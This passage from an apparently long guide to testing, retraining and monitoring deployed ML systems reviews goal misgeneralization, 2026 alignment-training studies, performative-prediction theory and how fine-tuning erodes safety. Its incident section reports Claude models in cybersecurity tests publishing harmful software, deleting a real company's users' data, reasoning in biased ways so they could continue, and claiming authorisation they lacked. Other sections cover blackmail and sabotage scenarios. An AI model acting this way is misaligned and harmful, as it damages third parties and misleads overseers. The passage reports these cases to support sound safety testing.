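In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening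 the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. However, a maze agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area. The kind of variety also matters. CoinRun's levels already had thousands of different layouts, which made the agent skilful but did not teach it that the coin was the goal.

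### Does alignment training carry over?

These were small programs playing simple games. Alignment training is meant to give language models the intended aims and restraints, but developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will encounter.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their three tests put a model in a fictional job where it could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it acted in these ways, averaged over the tests.

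| Extra training | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have the same score, but the advice-trained model's improvement had to carry over from a quite different situation, because in the advice conversations the model never faces a dilemma itself and takes no action. That model also had the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero,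 yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Similarly, KataGo's repairs stopped the attacks it had trained against but left it open to new ones.

The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate went back up to 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Gains from this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

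Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, got less encouraging results from a more controlled experiment. Alignment midtraining means training a model on documents about the intended behaviour before it learns to act as an assistant. The researchers invented a world in which the model assigns crews to trading ships. They wrote one set of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules and another about dispatchers who maximise profit. After midtraining on 190 million tokens from one set, each model learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The researchers then tested it on cases where they favoured different crews. In a second version,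 they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive.

| Midtraining documents | Choices that fit the documents, all examples ambiguous | Choices that fit the documents, 2% of examples conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined which motive the model learned, a real success for midtraining. But a few conflicting examples were enough to override the documents, probably for the same reason as in CoinRun. Those 164 were the only job examples that distinguished the two motives, just as the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins were the only ones that distinguished the coin from the end of the level. These few examples taught the CoinRun agent the right goal but taught the model the wrong one. Developers therefore have good reason to search the training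 data for cases where the intended aim conflicts with a likely substitute, and to check which of the two is rewarded.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had only read about. The job examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, and models followed those five almost perfectly with or without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. Midtraining also had much less effect when the models learned the job by reinforcement learning, without written reasoning, than when they learned it from examples.

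The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Baines and colleagues agree that midtraining helps when later training is consistent with it, which is roughly what Kutasov and colleagues tried to ensure. The studies also cover different subjects. Before alignment training begins, any language model has been trained on a great deal of text about why blackmail is wrong, but it has no prior reason to follow the rules of an invented shipping charter. Moral restraints may therefore transfer better than arbitrary ones, and most of the fund's trading limits are arbitrary in this sense. Baines and colleagues also used a much shortened version of the usual assistant training, and they caution that AI companies may do midtraining differently.

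Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgement without a new experiment, but it concerns the same family of models and is a good reason not to treat the good results on blackmail as typical.

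Uneven transfer would matter less if developers could predict it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, using 24 traits such as cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They pushed three models towards one trait at a time and measured how the other traits changed. They used up to four methods for each model: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended effect.

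Fine-tuning other models in the same way gave the best forecast of fine-tuning's side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Instructing the same model to show the trait gave 0.58, and Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting from a description of the experiment, reached about 0.35. The three models were slightly worse than Claude at predicting their own changes, getting the direction right 60% of the time compared with Claude's 64%.

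Some training that looked harmless had unwelcome side effects. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for duty-based ethics strengthened self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. For the fund, these side effects mean that an expert's opinion about what a round of training probably did is a poor substitute for measuring it. Trying the trait in a system prompt first is an easy way to find side effects worth measuring.

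### Answers and actions

Hunter and colleagues scored short written answers, and many safety tests do the same. A tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves. Relying on them means assuming that they predict what the model does once it has tools and memory, and that behaviour in some real situations predicts behaviour in others.

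Acting as an agent differs from answering a questionnaire in four ways. An agent receives a long, messy stream of inputs rather than one tidy paragraph. The agent's outputs are commands that tools carry out, and it can choose from far more options than the two or three on a form. It interacts with its surroundings over many steps. Its internal processing also differs, because it has to plan and keep track of a task.

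In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it would. An agent in the same position would have to infer this from lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about an upgrade. Nobody would ask whether it would copy itself or point out that it had a moral choice to make.

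Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say that the question is still open. The shipping experiment supports them. The 164 conflicting examples cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, but in ordinary conversation the two versions of the model showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. In a related experiment, a model quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew. By contrast, in Kutasov and colleagues' advice training, conversations alone changed what a model did with simulated tools. A model's answers and actions are therefore connected, but too loosely for a tester to infer one from the other.

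### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, Anthropic reported that several Claude models had attacked real organisations during tests that the models had been told were simulated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. Anthropic added a fourth, from January, in a longer assessment published in September.

An outside partner had built all the tests. In each one, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into the computers of a fictional organisation. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, as is normal for this kind of evaluation.

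Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and downloaded and deleted users' data. An internal research model decided that it was using a replica of the whole internet and broke into an outside system, but stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up. The test software didn't let it stop, and the model went on to attack a third party.

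In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now judges the behaviour misaligned because the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

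The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said so about 1% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while nobody had asked the original. The model's answers also shifted suspiciously during the run. When researchers paused copies of the run and asked about real-world effects, up to 88% of answers acknowledged them around the time the model committed to its plan. Later in the run, the share was mostly below 25%.

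Anthropic then replayed key moments and changed one thing at a time. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company, even if it only read the company's public pages.

| Change to the replay | Continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

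Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It was wrong about whether it had permission. When researchers asked only whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's system, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation. A tester who stopped at the first question would have recorded a sincere-looking answer without learning that the model would retract it under more specific questioning.

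Mythos 5, by contrast, went ahead about as often as before when it saw signs of a real environment just before committing to its plan, even though it said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Reminding it which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more steps in the meantime. A fund that states its trading limits once, at the top of a long prompt, therefore can't assume that the model will follow them as reliably a thousand decisions later.

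Anthropic considers the incidents serious but limited in kind. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It was judging its own products, and has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate too. The configuration error does not fully explain such behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

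Anthropic did not find a single cause. As in CoinRun, the models may have learned an assumption that was usually true in training. Many of their training environments were simulations, so they may have come to assume "this isn't real" whenever they were unsure. However, Mythos 5 used this excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and it did so less often as training went on.

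Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded it for accepting failure. The company released a version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of impossible tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released model, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.1. This adds to the evidence that alignment training can transfer, though the scores come from simulated scenarios.

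In one of those simulations, built by Anthropic, the only solution lay outside the systems the model was permitted to use. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief, correctly, that the systems or the people in it were fake. Even many more runs of such simulations therefore can't show what the same model would do if it were sure that the harm was real. The absolute rates may also be too high, because the program running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

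Anthropic's audits before release missed the problem. None included a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### Running the check

The check begins with a list of everything that will differ between testing and deployment. For the fund's trading agent, the list might look like this.

| | In testing | In deployment | What to try in a test |
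|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Software checks every trade | One exchange is not covered | Switch off the software's flags on one exchange |
| Targets | The agent can reach them within the rules | Some are out of reach | Set a target that only a breach could meet |
| Length of run | One day | Months | Start from the record of a thousand earlier decisions |
| Instructions | One clear rulebook | Emails that contradict it | Add an email from a manager asking for an exception |
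| Signs of reality | Round numbers, invented companies | Real names and prices | Use yesterday's real messages and prices |

The supervision and target rows matter most because those are the cases where the intended aim and a likely substitute would lead to different trades. For each important aim, the team should identify a simpler aim that would have earned the same rewards in training, then build a situation in which the two conflict.

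The team should then change one condition at a time. If the agent breaks a trading limit in 3 of 300 runs when it expects flags, and in 45 of 300 when it doesn't, that is strong evidence that it learned to avoid flags. If it breaks limits in 45 runs either way, the flags aren't the cause. It may be miscalculating the size of its holdings, as GPT-5.4 often did in live trading tests, and a calculator might fix that. Without the paired runs, the fund could easily mistake an arithmetic problem for a problem with the agent's values and retrain those instead.

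Changing one thing at a time can miss failures that need two changes together, as the audits of Mythos 5 did. Ten differences make 45 pairs. The 3/n rule requires 300 runs without a failure to put a 1% limit on the failure rate, so testing every pair would take 13,500 runs. A team that can't do that many could test the pairs it considers most dangerous, starting with an impossible target combined with a gap in supervision.

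In each run, the team should record what the agent did, such as the orders it sent and the files it opened, and score that separately from what it said. Questioning the agent is still useful, but the team should question a copy paused partway through the run, so that the questions don't affect the run itself. It should also phrase each question in several ways. If the agent's answers and actions disagree, the fund should decide whether to deploy it based on its actions.

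Some kinds of situation should stay out of training. The fund might train its agent on position limits, banned shares and confidential information, and keep market manipulation and orders to stop trading for the final test. Splitting the cases at random wouldn't be a substitute, because each test case would closely resemble cases in the training data. Good results on such cases can be reassuring but narrow, as Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate was. Once the team has used a kind of situation to fix the agent or to choose between versions, it no longer counts as held out. Anthropic has since added scenarios based on the incidents to its standard testing. These should catch a repeat, but catching the next unexpected problem will probably require different scenarios.

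The fund can make the agent less likely to recognise a test by feeding it live prices and messages and intercepting its orders before they reach the market. The agent would still notice if its orders never had an effect, so this works best for short runs. The team also has to check for itself that the test environment is sealed off, because the prompts in the 2026 incidents wrongly described the environment as sealed.

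The check should be repeated after any later fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can weaken restraints that held before. It detects only departures from the agent's instructions, so it would not have caught the pricing programs that kept prices high while following their instructions.

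## Deciding whether and how to retrain

When a system's results get worse because of outside drift, retraining the model on newer data often works. In a reactive environment, however, the newest data show how others responded to the old model, and they may respond differently to the new one.

### Stable models and optimal models

Retraining is a loop. A team deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits the next model to them and deploys that. If θₜ is the current model and D(θₜ) the distribution it produces, then

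θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the other model would itself produce. In symbols,

stable: θₛ minimises loss(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ

optimal: θₒ minimises loss(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

In the earlier example of the fund, a pattern earned £10,000 for every £1 million traded, less £2,000 for each £1 million the fund itself traded. Suppose the fund also counts risk as a cost of £2,000 × q², where q is the amount it trades in £ millions. If the latest data show a profit of £r per £1 million traded, the best amount to trade, based on those data, is q = r/4,000.

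A fund that starts from zero sees a rate of £10,000 and trades £2.5 million. The rate drops to £5,000, so the fund cuts its trade to £1.25 million, then raises it to £1.875 million, and eventually settles at about £1.67 million. That amount is stable and earns £5,556 after the cost of risk, but trading £1.25 million would earn £6,250, the most the fund can get.

Retraining can even lead the fund away from the best amount, £1.25 million. When the fund trades that amount, it observes a rate of £7,500 and predicts that trading £1.875 million would raise its net profit to £7,031. When it tries this, rivals react and the profit falls to £4,688. Each round of retraining treats the rivals' current behaviour as fixed, so it leaves out the profit lost when they react.

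Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a team can confirm that a model is stable by retraining on the data that resulted from deploying it. To confirm that the model is optimal, the team would have to know what data every other model would produce. If retraining barely changes the model, that is evidence of stability, but a much better model could still exist.

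### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < μ/B.

Here ε is again the sensitivity of the data to changes in the model. B measures how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the loss, and so how much it shifts the next model. μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less a given change in the data moves the model.

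In the fund's case, ε is 2,000, B is 1 and μ is 4,000, so εB/μ is 0.5 and each round halves the distance to the stable amount. If rivals cut the rate by £5,000 per million instead, the ratio would be 1.25 and the guarantee would no longer hold. The fund would trade £2.5 million, lose money, stop trading until the rate recovered, and then trade £2.5 million again, never settling.

Lee and Zrnic extend the condition to environments that also change for reasons other than the model. If α is the share of the data that the model doesn't affect, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − α)εB/μ. If half of the fund's observations come from markets too large for it to influence, the ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.625, and retraining converges as long as those markets don't change.

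If they don't, the stable point moves too. Lee and Zrnic measure performance by stability regret, the total extra loss compared with deploying each period's stable model. They prove that

stability regret ≤ K/(1 − γ) × (distance at the start + total movement of the stable point),

where γ is the largest value the multiplier can take and K limits how fast the loss can change with the model. If the stable point stops moving, total regret stays below a fixed number, so the average per month shrinks towards zero. If it moves by £0.2 million every month, the bound on average monthly regret never falls below 0.2K/(1 − γ), however long the fund keeps retraining. This is an upper limit, so the fund might do better, but the theorem no longer promises that persistence will pay off.

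Outside influences can therefore make retraining easier or harder. Lee and Zrnic illustrate this with records of 30,000 credit-card holders and simulated borrowers who adjust their features to get better scores. Retraining did better with a large unaffected part of the population if that part stayed the same, but with a small one if it changed at random every round. The borrowers' response followed a formula, so the experiment checks the theory but doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

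### A worked recursion

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simpler model in which anyone can follow the loop by hand. Suppose the average outcome is αf\* + βf, where f is the deployed prediction and f\* is a signal that doesn't depend on it. In this model, α is the strength of the signal and β is the model's influence on the outcome. If a team fits each new model by least squares, with a penalty δ on large predictions, then

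f_next = (αf\* + βf)/(1 + δ).

The table starts from f = 0 and sets both α and f\* to 1.

| Influence β | Penalty δ | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Approaches 2 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | Diverges |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.125, 0.406, 0.195 | Settles near 0.29 |

The first row could describe a fund whose forecasts other traders copy. Its forecast of a 2% return eventually comes true, so checking the forecast's accuracy would reveal no problem, even though half of that return exists only because of the forecast.

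In the second row, competitors' trades eliminate an edge. The fund forecasts a return of 1% and trades heavily, but rivals' trades push the return to −0.5%. The fund then bets the other way, rivals back off, and the swings grow. In general, the sequence converges only if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ.

The penalty in the third row stops the swings but makes the forecast wrong. When the forecast is 0.29, the true return is about 0.57, about twice as high. Without a penalty, the stable forecast would be 0.4, which would match the true return exactly. But "stable" means only that retraining on perfect data would return the same forecast. If the fund deployed 0.41, unpenalised retraining would give 0.385, then about 0.42, and the errors would keep growing.

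Hardt emphasises that the right penalty makes retraining find the direction of the signal even when the model's influence is much stronger. A fund that needs only a ranking of shares may not mind if all its forecasts are too small by the same factor. But the ranking can change if rivals react more strongly to some shares than to others. Suppose two shares have signals of 1 and 0.8, and the fund's influence on them is −0.8 and −0.1. Their stable forecasts are 0.56 and 0.73, so the share with the weaker signal ranks higher.

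### Estimating the reaction from successive updates

In this model, the fund can calculate β from two updates. In the third row, the forecast changed by 0.5 and then by −0.375. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives the correct β of −1.5. The fund can then calculate the signal and go straight to the stable forecast of 0.4.

The calculation fails if the signal drifts. Suppose the fund has no influence and uses no penalty, while the signal halves from 1 to 0.5 for outside reasons. Its forecasts are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the changes are 1 and −0.5. The formula gives a β of −0.5, and the fund would wrongly conclude that rivals were reacting to it. Hardt shows that successive updates can't separate the two causes without further assumptions about how the environment changes, so the fund needs the simultaneous or randomised comparisons described earlier.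 The formula also assumes unlimited data, whereas the noise in a fund's monthly returns would hide a small reaction.

### Learning from the whole history

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove most of the conditions on how people respond. Suppose a team deploys T models in turn, using an online algorithm whose ordinary regret, averaged over many rounds, is low. If the team then picks one of the T models at random for each use, the mixture is stable to within the total regret divided by T, even if a tiny change to the model makes the data jump.

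In one example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. No single prediction is stable, and if the model is retrained on only the latest outcome, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it is retrained on all past outcomes, its predictions approach 0.5, which is also the optimum in this case.

The same change helps the fund in the second row of the table. If it forecasts the average of all past returns rather than the latest one, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.39 and approach 0.4 without any penalty. Each new return has less weight in the average, so the fund stops overreacting.

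Old data also slow the response to outside drift, so the best amount of history depends on the cause of the change. Hardt's analysis of language models shows how large this delay can be. If 10% of the text for each new training round is real and the previous model wrote the rest, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by 10% each round and falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If the developers keep all earlier text in the training pool and add new text in the same proportions, the gap after t rounds is proportional to t^(−0.1), so reaching a tenth would take on the order of ten billion rounds. Both figures assume unlimited samples, so they leave out the risk that rare cases disappear from generated text.

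### What the theorems leave out

A stable mixture can still perform badly. Farina and Perdomo note that in some constructed cases, the stable models have the highest loss of any model on the data they produce. They also extend their result to environments that depend on every earlier model, but the guarantee there is low ordinary regret. By that measure, the system that lost 99 points in the earlier game after provoking its opponent would count as stable.

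This matters most with opponents who plan ahead. A gang could send thousands of honest payments through a new digital wallet for three months, wait for the bank to retrain, and then steal through the wallet. Each retraining would have fitted the data correctly. The theorem compares the bank's filters with a fixed filter on the same payments, so it doesn't account for what the gang would have done if the bank had never retrained on them.

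Competitors who also retrain cause a different difficulty. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier guarantee for several learners, which requires the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ratios to be below 1. If each fund has a ratio of 0.5, at most three funds can meet this condition. The new theorem has no such limit. If every fund uses a low-regret algorithm, the joint record of what they deployed is stable, meaning that no fund would have gained by using one fixed model against the others' recorded behaviour. But a fund cannot make its rivals use such algorithms, and the theorem doesn't cover harm to anyone else, such as customers who pay high prices.

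All of these results concern averages or eventual outcomes, but a safety limit applies in every round. Even on the path that settles at 0.4, the fund forecasts a return of 1% in the second round and gets −0.5%. If it has borrowed heavily, that loss could breach its quarterly limit. The fund should therefore simulate the sequence of updates and check the worst round as well as the last one. The proofs also rely on loss functions with convenient shapes, which those of large neural networks generally don't have.

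### Does harmless fine-tuning weaken safety training?

Retraining can also weaken a language model's earlier safety training, an effect that none of these theorems measure. Developers usually update a language model by fine-tuning it on examples of the new task, and this can weaken the safety training even if every example is harmless.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on ordinary instructions and answers, then counted its unsafe answers to harmful requests. They compared updating all the model's parameters to using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

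| Fine-tuning | Harmless examples | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All parameters | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All parameters | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples nearly destroyed the model's general knowledge, so a developer would probably notice that something was wrong. The last row is more worrying for someone who has to approve an update, because the model lost only about three points on MMLU but gave unsafe answers seven times as often.

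Guo and colleagues gave one version extra safety training on 256 examples, which cut its unsafe answers to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the share of unsafe answers to 85.7%. Choosing the fine-tuning examples that conflicted least with safety training helped in some cases, but more than half of the answers were still unsafe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters for toxic content don't catch harmless examples that weaken safety. A bank therefore can't confirm that an update is safe by inspecting the training data.

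The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example update, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example update. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but that fine-tuning has disrupted the link between detection and refusal. Forcing answers to begin with an apology also cut unsafe answers sharply, which fits this explanation.

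Other experiments had similar results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics alone substantially weakened safety, though less than harmful data did. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two small models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, and found that harmfulness rose in every set-up that used human-written answers. It rose much less when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, so unfamiliar content seems to cause more of the damage than fine-tuning itself.

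However, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings often cause this loss of safety. They cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The collapse in general knowledge in Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning suggests that their settings were also harsher than a careful developer would use.

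The training method matters too. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers. On five sets of harmful requests, the trained models were as safe as before or safer. Their theory explains when this should happen. If a model can approach a task in several ways, training changes their probabilities according to

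new probability ∝ old probability × exp(success rate/c),

where c is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Safety stays the same if safe and unsafe approaches succeed equally often, which is plausible for school mathematics.

It is much less plausible for a trading agent. Suppose the agent respects its limits 90% of the time, and reaches its profit target in half of those cases and in 80% of the cases where it breaks the limits. With c = 0.1, training would raise the share of rule-breaking from 10% to 69%. Checkable rewards are safe in this respect only if the check also covers the restraints.

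*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence about agents. Plaut gave four open models simulated tools and 144 tasks with hidden risks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. The models scored poorly on safety at first. Plaut trained them to act safely and then to be more helpful, and 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage. The study differs from the chat experiments in that safety mostly meant taking care with legitimate requests, the second stage penalised departures from the safety-trained model, and all training used LoRA. Plaut presents the result as a new line of evidence, not as a contradiction of earlier work.

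Plaut's models still showed a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Across all the training sequences, a straight line relating higher safety to lower helpfulness accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for both at once only moved a model along that line, even though the training data included agents that did well on both. A fund that fine-tunes its agent to complete more tasks should therefore expect the agent to lose some of its caution, even if it keeps most of it.

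These studies used fairly small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading commercial models. Their results broadly agree that whether an update weakens safety depends on the method, the settings and the amount of data, and that neither a harmless dataset nor a good score on the new task rules out a loss of safety.

### Keep, retrain, replace or withdraw

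Even when retraining improves predictions, it makes earlier test results less relevant and may set off another round of adaptation. The arrival of new data is therefore not a good enough reason to retrain. To decide, the team should read the table from the top and follow the first row that applies.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The system breaks an important restraint, or no available version keeps harm within the limits | Withdraw it |
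| Opponents keep finding new ways round each repaired version | Replace the part they exploit |
| Harm is approaching a limit, and a retrained version passes the tests below | Retrain |
| Harm is within the limits on recent data and the restraints hold | Keep it |

If none of the rows applies, for example when harm is rising for unknown reasons, the team should restrict the system while they investigate. The fund can trade smaller amounts, and the bank can send more payments to investigators.

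The team deals with broken restraints first because a good record on losses doesn't excuse them. It can bring the system back once it has found the cause and a corrected version has passed tests on situations that the team didn't use to make the correction. The team also needs a fallback for when the system is withdrawn. A fund can hold cash, but a bank that switches off its fraud filter without another defence would let in more fraud.

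Replacement means changing what the system depends on. Like the repaired Go programs, a retrained filter may stop every known attack and still fail against a new opponent. If criminals keep learning which payments the filter misses, the bank could require customers to confirm unusual payments in its app. Criminals would then have to deceive the customer as well as get past the filter, so the bank would also need to test whether they can trick customers into confirming.

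How the team should retrain depends on why the environment changed. If the cause was outside drift, the team should favour recent data. If the environment changed in reaction to the model, the team should make smaller changes, use more history or add a penalty. It should also try several scales of deployment, in case the stable policy is far from the best one. If the environment is both drifting and reacting, the team can keep recent data and limit how much the model may change in one update.

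### Tests to repeat after each update

The team should test the exact version it plans to deploy. In one of Fraser and colleagues' set-ups, changing only the random seed moved a harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82, so another model trained on the same data is a poor substitute. If the team chooses the safest of several versions, it should retest that version on new cases, as it would a strategy chosen from many backtests.

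The tests start by measuring harm on recent data that the team left out of training. They should include the decision thresholds, because retraining can change what a score means. A rule that blocks payments scored above 0.9 might block one payment in 1,000 with the old model and one in 200 with the new one. The team should then compare the old and new versions side by side on a small share of real cases.

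Next, the team should test the updated system against simulated competitors that also retrain, over enough rounds to show whether the updates settle down and how bad the worst round is. It should also test the system against attacks from both old and newly trained opponents. Finally, it should repeat its checks of the system's aims and restraints, including how the system handles harmful requests, impossible targets and gaps in supervision.

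The team should compare each update's test results with those of the version it originally approved, not only with last month's. Suppose an agent breaks a restraint in 2% of runs and each monthly update adds one percentage point to that rate. In a test of 300 runs, the team would expect about six breaches one month and nine the next, a difference that could easily be chance. After a year of updates that each looked acceptable, the rate would be 14%.

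Testing also limits how often a team can safely retrain. If full testing takes six weeks, a bank that updates its filter every month is always running a version it hasn't finished testing. The bank can speed up the tests or update less often. If the environment changes too fast for either to work, it has a reason to rely less on the learned model.

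## Monitoring the deployed system and limiting the damage

A system can pass all its tests and still become unsafe a month after launch because the world has changed. Monitoring can reveal this, but usually only after some harm has happened. The team therefore needs to know how much harm can build up before an alarm, and to set limits that keep the damage tolerable if the alarm comes late or never.

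### What to watch

| What to watch | Bank's fraud filter | Fund's trading model | How soon the team knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of payments from each country | Volatility and trading volume | At once |
| Actions | Share of payments blocked | Orders sent and size of holdings | At once |
| Other agents' responses | Payments clustering just below a threshold | Price moves just before the fund's regular orders | Days or weeks |
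| Outcomes | Frauds that got through | Losses, and whether the strategy still has an edge | Weeks for fraud, seconds for losses, years for an edge |

Outcomes matter most, but the bank learns about many frauds only when customers complain. It can learn some outcomes sooner by having investigators check a random sample of the payments the filter let through. Criminals can't learn to avoid a random check, and the sample gives a fair estimate of the fraud rate among those payments.

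Operators can monitor a system's actions without outcome labels. If a bank's payment filter suddenly blocks far more payments than usual, the bank can see this within the hour, though it still has to find out why.

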